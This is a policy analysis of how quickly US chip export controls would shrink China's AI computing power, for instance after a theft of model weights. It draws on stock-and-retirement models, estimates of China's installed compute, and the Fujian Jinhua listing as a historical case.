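# How long tighter chip controls take to reduce a rival's computing power, and whether that is soon enough after a theft of model weights

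## What a chip control stops, and what it leaves in place

Export controls on AI chips forbid the sale of advanced processors to certain countries or firms, or allow it only under licence. Most also cover the memory, machines and software used to make the processors. The largest programme is American. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes export rules, prohibited the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI and restricted the equipment and software for making them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as slowing rivals' technological progress, especially that of their armed forces. BIS tightened the rules in October 2023 and has extended them several times since, most recently in November 2026.

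A government might also tighten its chip controls after learning that a rival state has copied a leading AI model from the company that built it. How soon would the rival then have less computing power, and would the stolen model still be worth having by that time? In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Lohn (2026) argued that China's motives for such a theft had been limited until recently but were now growing. The leading systems have begun to give a tactical advantage in cybersecurity, and Anthropic, a US developer, had not opened its Mythos model to outside testing, so a government that wanted to know what Mythos could do would have to steal it.

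The thief would take the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model and, according to RAND's report on securing them, encode its core capabilities. Weights are expensive to produce but easy to copy, and any number of people can hold the same set at once. Using them requires a computer, however, and each running copy occupies hardware roughly in proportion to the model's size. The thief's chips therefore limit how many copies it can run, but a few copies need few chips. Heim and Huang write in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* that a shortage of computing power can seriously obstruct mass surveillance, which needs a model running at great scale, but has less effect on an application with a single user.

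### From chipmaking tool to running model

A company such as Nvidia, the US firm that dominates the AI chip market, spends a year or longer designing a chip. *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) adapted from a report by Erich Grunewald and Christopher Phenicie, describes what happens next. The designer sends its files to a fabrication plant, or fab, where tools deposit layers of material on a silicon wafer, print patterns on them with light (lithography) and etch away the excess, over hundreds of steps. Workers at another plant cut the wafer into dies, the individual pieces of processed silicon that do the arithmetic.

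Two or three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the die and feeds it data, which is made separately from the die. A packaging plant joins dies and HBM into one package. Manufacturers then mount the packages on boards and build the boards into servers, which go into data-centre racks. Developers use the servers to train models or deploy them (run them for users).

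Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip supply, assumes in its model that about 10 weeks pass between the completion of a logic wafer and the sale of the chip made from it, with a range of 8 to 14. For packaging it assumes about 8 weeks. These assumptions leave out the time needed to make the wafer and everything after the sale. They imply that if a foreign fab stops delivering wafers to a chip designer, finished chips will keep appearing for about ten more weeks, even if the designer has no stockpile.

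A cut-off does the most damage when it targets the scarcest input. On the world market in 2025, advanced packaging and HBM were scarcer than advanced logic dies. Epoch AI found that the four largest Western designers of AI chips used over 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging capacity and HBM by value, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic dies. China is short of both dies and memory. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) puts Chinese logic production three to five years behind TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips, and Chinese memory three to four years behind the leaders.

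### Five kinds of restriction

Governments can intervene at several points along this chain, and the choice of point largely decides what the rival keeps.

| Restriction | Step where it acts | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | Delivery of packaged chips and servers | Data centres already running, chips bought earlier, domestic chips |
| Components (dies, HBM) | Packaging | Packaging of parts already in storage or made at home |
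| Chipmaking tools | Equipping of fabs | Production on tools already installed |
| Listing of one firm | All controlled supplies to that firm | Purchases by unlisted firms, the listed firm's own stores |
| Rented computing power | Access to data centres abroad | Data centres at home |

The October 2022 rules introduced controls on finished chips, and by 2026 these controls had spread well beyond China. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that exporters already needed a licence for about 40 countries before the latest rule, and for Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. BIS restricted exports of HBM, a component, in December 2024. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes the October 2023 package, in which BIS controlled more types of manufacturing equipment and added 13 organisations to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's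 register of foreign organisations that may receive US-controlled items only under licence. The package also restricted fabs anywhere in the world from sending chips to the listed parties.

Chip controls long failed to cover rented computing power, because renting moves no chips across a border. A Chinese developer could lease Nvidia chips in a foreign data centre that it could not lawfully import. The interim rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that the requirement can apply after the original export, so a data centre abroad may need authorisation for chips it has already installed if it starts using them to serve such customers. None of the other four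 kinds of control applies to running hardware in this way. The same rule dropped an earlier export control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) records. BIS had announced in 2025 that it would not enforce that control, and a licence requirement would have done little to deter a thief.

Each of the five controls lets some computing power through. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) lists three ways in which Chinese developers try to close the gap in computing power: smuggled chips, remote access to foreign hardware and chips made in China. Lohn refers to billions of dollars' worth of smuggled chips.

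### Stock, inflow and two kinds of fall

The computing power that a country's developers can actually use, whether they own it or rent it, is its deployed compute. Most of it sits in the installed stock, all the chips running in data centres at a given date. Each period brings an inflow of new chips and some retirements of old ones:

$$K_{t+1} = K_t + I_t - R_t$$

where $K$ is the installed stock, $I$ the inflow and $R$ the chips that fail or that owners retire. Apart from the rule on rented compute, every restriction in the table works on $I$. The stock $K$ stays where it is, and in China's case it is large.

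Stockpiles delay the effect further. A stockpile is a store of chips, components or tools that a buyer has paid for but not yet used, often because it expected a restriction. If a firm holds $S$ units and uses $u$ a month, it can continue at that rate for $S/u$ months after the last delivery. Governments often lengthen this period by signalling a rule long before it takes effect. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) lists slow regulatory updates, which gave Chinese buyers time to stockpile, among the gaps that helped the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Sastry and colleagues mention reports of Chinese firms amassing chipmaking equipment ahead of expected controls.

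The lag is the time from a restriction taking effect to the rival having measurably less compute than it would otherwise have had. This is a weaker condition than an absolute fall, in which the rival's own compute shrinks, and it differs from a relative fall, in which the rival's share of the world's compute shrinks. A Federal Reserve analysis of October 2025, cited by Just Security, put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent. Call the world total 100, and suppose for illustration that every country's stock would double in a year without the control. China would then go from 14 to 28. If a control halved its inflow, China would reach 21, which is 50 per cent more than it started with, so there would be no absolute fall. But it would have a quarter less than it would have had without the control, and its share would have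 dropped from 14 per cent to about 11. Even if the control stopped the inflow completely, China would still have 14 at the end of the year, or 7.5 per cent of the world total, and its stock would shrink only when chips began to fail or their owners retired them.

Nobody observes how much computing power a rival would have had without the controls. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* measures the effect of the tool controls by assuming that, without them, SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, would be a close second to TSMC. That may well be right, but the measured effect depends on how large SMIC is assumed to be. A relative fall in computing power is easier to observe but also easier to misread, since a country's share can shrink merely because others build faster. Absolute progress can also hide a relative fall. Epoch AI expects the AI chips of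 Huawei, China's main designer, to keep improving but not to close the gap with Nvidia this decade.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, proposes stricter limits on sales of chipmaking tools than on sales of chips, because AI chips typically last only a few years and so raise a country's computing capacity for a relatively short time. A chipmaking tool goes on producing new chips. Withholding tools takes longer to affect a rival's computing power than withholding chips, but the effect lasts longer.

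### What analysts expected

In January 2025, fifteen months after the October 2023 rules, Heim and Huang thought it was too early to look for results because hardware controls "operate with a time lag". Chinese companies were still running data centres of tens of thousands of chips built before the restrictions, while US companies were building with hundreds of thousands. They expected the real test to come when the Chinese sites needed upgrading or expansion. Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. A new generation of chips takes two to three years to develop and reach users, so a fixed performance limit excludes little at first and more with every generation.

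This is plausible, and also convenient, since a defender of controls can say at almost any date that they have not yet had time to work. Heim and Huang's own article contains some evidence against this view. It quotes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, saying that his company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money, so at least one developer already felt a shortage.

In a 2025 online exchange with the policy researcher David Manheim, Grunewald estimated that it takes 6 to 12 months to procure and install chips, and another 6 to 18 months to develop and train a model on them. That adds up to a delay of 12 to 30 months, which Grunewald rounded to one or two years. He expected effects on deployment to come sooner, and concluded that chip controls decided in 2025 could start to affect Chinese models in 2027.

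Grunewald had a precedent for controls on chipmaking tools. Chinese fabs have been unable to buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, the most advanced kind, since 2019, and he judged that this was visibly holding SMIC back as early as 2023. He expected new tool controls to reduce chip production in the late 2020s and to affect models one to two years later, around 2030. The delay for controls on memory and chip-design software probably fell somewhere between the delays for chips and tools.

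These are an expert's rules of thumb, not figures from a dataset. They also cover the time needed to train a new model, which a state with stolen weights can skip. That leaves only the 6 to 12 months for buying and installing chips, which is the wait between ordering chips and switching them on, not the time a ban takes to have an effect. A ban that halts deliveries stops chips due next week as well as those due next year, so a rival with no stockpile could fall short within weeks, while one with a large stockpile might not for a year or more.

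### Manheim's objection

Manheim had opened the exchange by arguing that chip policy comes too late if AI timelines are short and matters little if they are long. If AI takes off soon, the location of the chips is already settled, because policies on fabs and power supply take effect over a decade, and not before 2028. If AI develops gradually, adding perhaps 1 to 5 per cent a year to economic growth by 2030, it spreads everywhere long before any country gains a decisive lead, and the gains go to whoever uses the models. He regarded restrictions as a kind of tax that raises the price for restricted buyers and lets smugglers profit as long as the price gap lasts. Less efficient chips are also still worth running wherever electricity is cheap enough.

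One participant answered that computing power would matter even between countries with equally good models, because with a ten-to-one advantage the United States could run ten times as many AI agents as China. Stolen weights would make the models equal, and on the Federal Reserve's shares the United States could then run about five times as many copies as China. The same participant doubted that cheap electricity could make up for poor chips, noting that DeepSeek had tried all year, without success, to train its model on Huawei hardware. DeepSeek's failure is now dated evidence. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* cites GLM-5, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, as similar to US models in coding ability while relying entirely on Chinese chips. However, CEIAS still finds that Chinese developers prefer Nvidia for training.

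Manheim accepted Grunewald's dates for chips and for tools, and admitted that he had not distinguished clearly enough between the two and that his split between short and long timelines was too simple. He had also thought of rented computing power as a close substitute for owned chips, but Grunewald persuaded him otherwise, arguing that large developers want control over their own clusters, that Chinese privacy law complicates the use of foreign clouds, and that the US government could probably cut off most large-scale renting. Manheim wrote in a note added to his original argument that chip export controls would likely matter, but he remained unconvinced about policy on chip production.

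Manheim still held that 2030 was too late. Grunewald had cited the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose median date for AI that outperforms the best human programmers was then 2029, and a control on chipmaking tools that starts to affect models in 2030 is too late for that forecast. Manheim seems right about this, and Grunewald's estimates don't contradict him. The objection is much weaker against controls on finished chips, which Grunewald estimates start to matter within a year or two.

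Other writers draw the opposite conclusion from timelines. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* argues that chip controls could effectively limit China's deployment if transformative AI arrives within two or three years. Brookings argues that they make less sense if superintelligence is not imminent, since they would cut US suppliers out of the top end of the world's biggest chip market and let Chinese chips replace them. Much of the disagreement arises because both discuss finished chips, while Manheim's original case was largely about where to build fabs and power plants.

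After a theft, chip controls would need to take effect sooner than any of these forecasts predicts. The stolen model loses its special value once the rival's own developers can match it. Lohn puts Chinese models about half a year behind the leading US ones, and Grunewald allows at least that long for buying and installing chips.

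## How quickly an installed stock of chips shrinks after supplies stop

Even if a control stopped all foreign chips from entering China, the data centres already running there would lose computing power only as chips broke down or their owners switched them off. How fast total computing power fell would depend on how many chips China has, how quickly they drop out of use, and how many its own factories can add. Nobody knows any of the three precisely, but the errors affect the estimate less than one might expect.

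### The stock equation

If chips arrive and drop out steadily through the year, the stock equation from the previous section becomes a formula for any moment after the cut-off:

$$K(t) = K_0\,e^{-dt} + F\,\frac{1-e^{-dt}}{d}$$

Here $K(t)$ is the installed stock $t$ years after supplies stop, and $K_0$ is the stock on the day they stop. The unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which counts chips by their arithmetic speed relative to Nvidia's H100. The yearly retirement rate $d$ is the fraction of working chips that drops out of use each year, for any reason. $F$ is the yearly inflow that continues despite the control, such as chips made domestically or smuggled in. The first term is the part of the original stock still in use, and the second is the new chips still in use. Over a year or less, the second term is close to $F \times t$ because few new chips have been retired.

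The rival's own stock shrinks only while fewer chips arrive than are retired ($F < dK_0$). With a stock of 1.8 million H100e and a retirement rate of 9 per cent, the threshold is 162,000 H100e a year. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for Huawei add up to about 528,000 in 2025, more than three times as much. At that retirement rate, China's stock would still grow if foreign chips stopped arriving, but more slowly.

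After time $t$, a control leaves the rival's stock smaller than it would otherwise have been by the lost annual inflow multiplied by $(1-e^{-dt})/d$. Over short periods, this is roughly the lost inflow times the time elapsed. The initial stock $K_0$ cancels out because it is the same with or without the control. A control that removes 400,000 H100e a year therefore leaves the rival about 200,000 H100e short after six months, whether its existing data centres are old or new.

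### Broken chips and outdated chips

A chip can leave the stock because it breaks or because its owner no longer finds it worth running. The best-known failure rate comes from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's 2024 paper, covers 54 days of that run, during which 419 unexpected interruptions occurred. Meta traced 148 of them to faulty processors and 72 to the processors' high-bandwidth memory. If each of those 220 events cost one chip, Meta lost 1.34 per cent of its chips in 54 days:

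$$\frac{220}{16{,}384} \times \frac{365}{54} \approx 0.09$$

The 9 per cent figure, which comes from that calculation, probably overstates permanent losses, since a chip that interrupts a training run may work again after a restart or a repair. The chips were also fairly new and heavily used, and electronic parts often fail early. The figure is also dated, because it describes one run on a design that Nvidia has since followed with two newer generations. The B200, from the first of those generations, draws 1,200 watts against the H100's 700 and may fail at a different rate.

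Cloud companies' accounts of their older chips are hard to reconcile with a more alarming claim, which Tom's Hardware reported in October 2024. An unnamed Google architect said that data-centre chips under typical AI loads last one or two years, and three at most. But Michael Intrator, chief executive of the American cloud company CoreWeave, told CNBC in November 2025 that customers had booked all of its A100s, a design from 2020. At about the same time, Amin Vahdat, a Google vice-president, said that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs, its own AI chips, were fully used. Both men had a commercial interest in long-lived chips, and neither said how many of the original units had failed.

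Depreciation schedules, the periods over which companies spread the cost of equipment in their accounts, fall in between. Meta moved to five and a half years for most of its servers in 2025, while Amazon shortened the period for some of its equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Because these periods reflect what accountants expect a server to be worth, they are weak evidence of when it will stop working.

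Chips become obsolete for training the largest models sooner than for other work. Epoch AI measured the time between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, counting a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it appeared. For the five designs it counted from Nvidia's V100 onwards, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years. The median leaves out designs that had trained a frontier model in the seven months before the analysis, since developers might use them for frontier training again. After its last frontier run, a chip can still train smaller models or run finished ones, which is what a holder of stolen weights would mostly want it for.

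Chips can become unimportant while they still work. Epoch AI estimates that Volta chips, the generation that includes the V100, supplied 63 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips in early 2021 and 2 per cent at the end of 2024. Volta's own computing power fell by only about a quarter over that period. Its share fell almost entirely because newer chips increased the total more than twentyfold.

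A state that is short of chips has good reason to keep old ones running. A company that can buy freely retires a working chip when a new one would earn more from the same electricity and floor space. If it can't get a new one, the old chip is worth running as long as its output is worth more than the power it uses. China has a further reason to keep old Nvidia chips, because the software for Chinese chips is bug-prone and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI.

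Scarcity could also raise the failure rate. Nvidia would not service clusters of smuggled chips, and analysts do not know how well other engineers can repair them. A fleet without spare parts might lose more than 9 per cent a year, though its owners could strip broken servers for parts. For a country under embargo, 9 per cent seems a reasonable central value, and a three-year life seems pessimistic.

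### How much computing power China has

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published the most detailed public inventory of China's chips, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in 2026. Its analyst Aqib Zakaria tried to count every chip, grouping them by how Chinese users had obtained them.

| Source | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
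| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The estimates of legal imports are the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. These imports include about 198,000 A100s, 237,000 A800s and H800s (which Nvidia modified to fit the first US limits), and 1.5 million slower H20s. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 H100e of the Chinese-made total, and a dozen or so smaller designers account for most of the rest. Company reports are fairly useful for estimating how many Chinese chips exist, but less useful for judging whether those chips perform as advertised.

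The other two rows are based on Monte Carlo simulations. The analyst gives each uncertain input a range, a computer draws values from those ranges many thousands of times, and the analyst reads the median and spread from the results. Zakaria's median for smuggling in 2025 was 240,000 H100e until news broke of an alleged scheme at the server maker Supermicro involving about $2.5 billion in Nvidia hardware. He then raised the lower bound, which increased the median by 30 per cent to 312,000.

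The largest unknown for rented chips is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that links ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, with the US cloud company Oracle. Zakaria added a multiplier for undiscovered deals. When ChinaTalk asked the four biggest American cloud providers what share of their capacity serves Chinese firms, none would say. Zakaria thought network delays would keep Chinese developers from using much of this capacity for large training runs. A reader of the article disagreed and suspected that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad were the bigger obstacle.

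The stated range for the total may also be too wide. It almost exactly matches the sums of the four lower ends (1.75 million) and the four upper ends (4.8 million) in the table, but the total would reach those extremes only if all four errors went the same way at once. If the errors are independent, the true 90 per cent range is narrower, though still wide.

A second analyst, Nick Corvino, approached the question from the demand side, and he and Zakaria compared notes only after both had finished. ChinaTalk published his result a day after Zakaria's. He estimated that Chinese AI services, from chatbots to video surveillance, keep the equivalent of 237,000 H100s busy around the clock. Chips that serve users sit idle at night and between requests, so he divided by an assumed 55 per cent utilisation to get 431,000. For training, he took the computing time that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model,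 raised it by half because he suspected underreporting, and extended the calculation to other developers. This gave 298 million H100e-hours a year, or 128,000 dedicated chips if training clusters run for four months of the year at 80 per cent utilisation. Adding the chips for services and training gives a minimum of about 558,000 H100e.

To estimate China's whole fleet from that minimum, Corvino assumed that only 20 per cent of it is working at any moment, with the rest in transit, being installed, idle between training runs or held in reserve. Dividing by 20 per cent gives 2.8 million, the same as Zakaria's count. But Corvino took the 20 per cent from conversations and common opinion, and the answer would have been 5.6 million at 10 per cent or 1.9 million at 30 per cent. The demand-side estimate is consistent with the inventory, but a range this wide could hardly have contradicted it.

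More recent work has mostly revised the smuggling figure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined two estimates. One started with the chips that prosecutors or journalists say left legitimate supply chains, close to 300,000 H100e, and scaled them up on the assumption that investigators detect perhaps a quarter of such cases. The other multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the volume each handles. Much of the difference from ChinaTalk's figure arises because Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in more of the powerful Blackwell generation in 2025, so a similar number of packages carries more computing power. Trade statistics offer some independent support. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server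 imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Published figures for China's share of world computing power range from 5 to 14 per cent, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, but it covers only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese customers bought openly. ChinaTalk's inventory, which also includes smuggled chips and those from smaller Chinese designers, comes to 1.8 million H100 equivalents inside China, about 9 per cent of Epoch AI's world total of 20 million. Including rented chips raises the share to 14 per cent. In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that about 10 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022, including Chinese-made chips, had ended up in China, which is close to the 9 per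 cent figure.

A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops (quadrillions of operations a second) at the end of 2025. An H100 performs almost one petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic and about two in 8-bit. The official figure would equal 1.6 million H100s if it counts 16-bit operations, which would be close to the 1.8 million, and 0.8 million if it counts 8-bit ones.

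H100e may be a misleading unit for measuring how well a stock of chips can run a stolen model. An H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, but it has high memory bandwidth, and Zakaria considers it arguably better than the H100 at serving users. If each H20 counted as one H100, the stock inside China would be about 3.1 million H100e.

### What is left after a year

Take the 1.8 million H100e inside China as $K_0$. Rented chips stay out of the example because the host country can cut them off directly, as the American rule of November 2026 attempts to do. With no inflow at all and $d = 0.09$, the stock after one year is

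$$K(1) = 1.8 \times e^{-0.09} \approx 1.65 \text{ million,}$$

or 91 per cent of what it was. After six months, the time by which Chinese models trailed American ones in Lohn's estimate, 96 per cent would remain. Half the stock would last for nearly eight years.

China's share of the world's compute falls much faster, because everyone else keeps buying. Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to quarterly chip sales since 2022 and found that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3 times a year, with a 90 per cent range of 2.7 to 4.1. If $G$ is that yearly growth factor, a stock without inflow loses half its share in

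$$T_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln G + d}$$

years. For $G = 3.3$ and $d = 0.09$, this gives 0.54 years, or about six and a half months. If no chip ever failed it would be seven months. With a three-year average life, which means $d = 1/3$, it would be five and a half. Since the starting stock does not appear in the formula, all the uncertainty about smuggling and Huawei's true output leaves this result alone.

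The 3.3 figure includes the surge of 2023. Quarterly additions of computing capacity grew about sixfold that year and have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to an analysis Epoch AI published in October 2026. At the slower pace, the halving time is a little over eight months.

A complete stop is unrealistic because China makes its own chips. Suppose domestic factories add 880,000 H100e a year, two-thirds more than Huawei's estimated output in 2025. The table gives the stock after one year, and the share as a percentage of its level at the cut-off.

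| Case | Stock after one year | Remaining share, world growing 3.3× | Remaining share, world growing 2.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% retirement, no inflow | 1.65 million | 28% | 37% |
| 9% retirement, 880,000 a year | 2.49 million | 42% | 55% |
| Three-year life, no inflow | 1.29 million | 22% | 29% |
| Three-year life, 880,000 a year | 2.04 million | 34% | 45% |

With domestic production, China has more computing power after a year than before, even if chips last only three years on average. Its share of the world's compute still drops to roughly 40 per cent of its starting value if world compute grows 3.3 times a year, and to 55 per cent if it grows 2.5 times. Assuming a three-year chip life instead of 9 per cent annual retirement almost quadruples the retirement rate and lowers these figures by six to ten percentage points. Cutting off domestic production as well would lower them by 12 to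 18 points, and changing the assumed world growth rate shifts the result by a similar amount.

The three-year case probably exaggerates the early losses, because the formula assumes that a new chip is as likely to fail as an old one, and the Chinese fleet is young. If every chip instead lasted exactly three years, only the chips sold before 2024 would have failed by the end of 2026, a year after a cut-off at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's counts of the A100, A800, H800 and AMD's equivalent of the A100 add up to about 218,000 H100e, or some 12 per cent of the stock, and some older Chinese chips would add to that. The formula gives a loss of 28 per cent. Failures would rival growth elsewhere as a cause of the falling share only if chips lasted one year on average, the bottom of the Google architect's range, and the A100s still in service are evidence against that.

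China's share of the world's computing capacity may fall faster for running models than for training them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running AI agents) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. If China added no chips and lost only those that failed, its share of agentic inference capacity would halve in about five months.

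A control can shrink a rival's share of the world's computing power within months. The share falls mostly because other countries' fleets grow, and the control adds to the fall by keeping the rival from growing along with them. By Epoch AI's count of openly bought chips, China's share was already falling before 2026.

A thief might notice little of this shrinkage. If China uses only a fifth of its fleet at any moment, as Corvino assumed, its developers could make up for a year of failures by raising that share from 20 to 22 per cent. Some of the idle capacity is also hardware that has not yet entered service. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that weeks or months can pass between the delivery of chips and their first use in a data centre, and that servers may have to be assembled first. The number of chips at work in China could therefore keep rising for a while after the last shipment.

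## Two company listings: Fujian Jinhua in 2018 and Huawei from 2019

The calculation above starts on the day supplies stop, so it leaves out the time a government takes to act and the time a company can run on its stockpiles. US measures against two Chinese companies provide dates for both. Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned maker of memory chips, was added to the Entity List in October 2018, after prosecutors in Taiwan had linked it to a theft of trade secrets. Huawei was added in May 2019 and came under a much stricter rule a year later.

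### The alleged theft from Micron

Stephen Chen ran the Taiwanese subsidiary of Micron, the only US maker of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory in computers and phones. According to prosecutors in the U.S. Department of Justice's *PRC State-Owned Company, Taiwan Company, and Three Individuals Charged With Economic Espionage* (2018), Chen resigned in July 2015, joined the Taiwanese contract chipmaker UMC almost at once and recruited former colleagues. They say two of these recruits brought Micron's secrets with them, and that one had downloaded more than 900 confidential files. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the indictment lists at least eight trade secrets and dates the departures to 2015 and 2016.

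The Chinese state founded Jinhua in February 2016, after Chen had left Micron, for the sole purpose of making DRAM. That May, Jinhua began a joint project with UMC. According to Design & Reuse's *UMC Halts R&D Project with China Chipmaker* (2018), Jinhua supplied money and equipment, UMC developed the technology at its plant in Tainan, and the two would own the result jointly. Chen later became Jinhua's president.

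| Date | Event | Months from the listing |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Chen leaves Micron's subsidiary for UMC | −39 |
| May 2016 | UMC and Jinhua begin their DRAM project | −29 |
| August 2017 | Taiwan indicts UMC and three of its employees | −14 |
| December 2017 | Micron sues UMC and Jinhua in California | −10 |
| 27 September 2018 | US prosecutors file a sealed indictment | −1 |
| 30 October 2018 | Jinhua's listing takes effect | 0 |
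| 31 October 2018 | UMC suspends its work for Jinhua | 0 |
| March 2019 | Expected end of production | +5 |
| November 2022 | Press reports place Huawei engineers at the plant | +49 |
| February 2024 | A US judge acquits Jinhua | +64 |

If the theft dates from July 2015, the penalty came 39 months later, and production was expected to end 44 months after the theft. The penalty came 14 months after the Taiwanese indictments, by which time the US government almost certainly knew about the case. Micron's chronology, in Semiconductor Digest's *Micron provides statement on U.S. Department of Justice indictments*, lists lawsuits during part of those 14 months. UMC and Jinhua sued Micron's Chinese subsidiaries for patent infringement in January 2018.

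A lack of proof does not explain the wait, because a listing needs little proof. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018) rests on "reasonable cause to believe" that a company threatens US security interests, and it does not mention theft. The government also did not wait for a verdict. It listed Jinhua more than five years before 27 February 2024, when Judge Maxine Chesney found the company not guilty in a non-jury trial, as Reuters reported in GDN Online's *Chinese firm Fujian Jinhua cleared of US allegations*. Bloomberg's *Chinese Chipmaker Cleared in U.S. Criminal Trade Secrets Case* (2024) called the verdict a setback for the Justice Department's campaign against Chinese intellectual-property theft.

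In *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd to the Entity List* (2018), the U.S. Department of Commerce said it was acting then because Jinhua was close to completing a large amount of DRAM capacity, probably with US technology, and its output would threaten the American firms that supply memory for military systems. Stolen know-how for making memory is of little use without a plant, and Jinhua had needed more than two years to build one. The US government could therefore act three years after the alleged theft and still do so before mass production began. Waiting that long after a theft of model weights would be too late to keep the thief from using the model, since the thief can run it on computers it already owns.

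### How fast Jinhua's plant emptied

The listing took effect on the day it was published, with a presumption that BIS would refuse any licence. It exempted only goods already aboard a carrier. Staff from Applied Materials, a US toolmaker, left that day, according to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018). KLA-Tencor and Lam Research, also US toolmakers, recalled their engineers. ASML, the Dutch company whose lithography machines the plant relied on, left within days and abandoned work on a second production line. Reuters' *Taiwan's UMC halts R&D with Chinese semiconductor firm after U.S. ban* (2018) reported UMC's statement that it would suspend its research for Jinhua until the authorities allowed it to resume.

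The plant kept going for a while without them. It had about 1,000 staff and a pilot line producing 5,000 usable wafers a month. The Chinese toolmaker NAURA still delivered equipment, and lorries still brought chemicals. Managers looked for suppliers in Japan and South Korea. Many employees expected a political rescue, because President Trump had lifted a similar ban on the telecoms company ZTE earlier that year after a request from Xi Jinping.

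By late January 2019 the imported materials were running out. A Financial Times report reprinted by BusinessDay quoted people close to the company who expected production to stop by March. More than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers UMC had sent to Jinhua had gone home. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*, citing a Korean newspaper, reported that UMC had dissolved the team that developed DRAM with Jinhua. The March date was only a forecast, and although *Huawei leading China chip dream revival* (Manners, 2022) later confirmed that sanctions had forced the plant to shut, it gave no date.

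The penalty took about five months to stop Jinhua's pilot line, but the line's 5,000 wafers a month were a small part of the loss. Jinhua had been within months of starting full-scale production of some 60,000 wafers a month, and the ban on tools ended that plan at once. Its reserve of materials was also small. If the pilot line used materials in proportion to its output, a reserve that lasted five months at 5,000 wafers a month would have lasted less than two weeks at 60,000.

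The five months reflect both the listing and the criminal charges that the US government unsealed at the start of November, and it is hard to say how much the listing achieved alone. Two of the returning engineers told the Financial Times that some of their Taiwanese colleagues had left immediately after the charges, and that most had followed over the next two months on UMC's advice. A US official attributed the departures to fear of prosecution. A listing restricts goods, software and technology, so it would not by itself have made a Taiwanese engineer afraid to work in Jinjiang.

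Jinhua's fall also did not hold back China's memory industry for long. Analysts at Samsung Securities wrote in November 2018 that most market watchers expected both Jinhua and its rival in Hefei, now called CXMT, to be forced out of the market. CXMT is now the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with 9.5 per cent of global revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026).

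### A customer for Jinhua

Jinhua's plant stood idle for more than three and a half years, if production did stop in March 2019. In November 2022, Lu's *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei* relayed a Nikkei Asia report that Huawei engineers had arrived to help restart the plant and refit it for logic chips, which perform calculations. The plant seems to have ended up making memory chips instead. At some later point TrendForce, a research firm, described Jinhua as making small batches of low-grade DRAM for consumer electronics with Huawei's support.

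Jinhua's output has grown to 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and about 90 per cent of it goes to Huawei. These figures depend largely on anonymous sources. If they are right, Jinhua now has between two-thirds and five-sixths of the capacity it had planned to start up eight years earlier. Jinhua makes DDR4, an older type of memory that the big suppliers are abandoning, though a shortage raised its price by as much as half in the first quarter of 2026.

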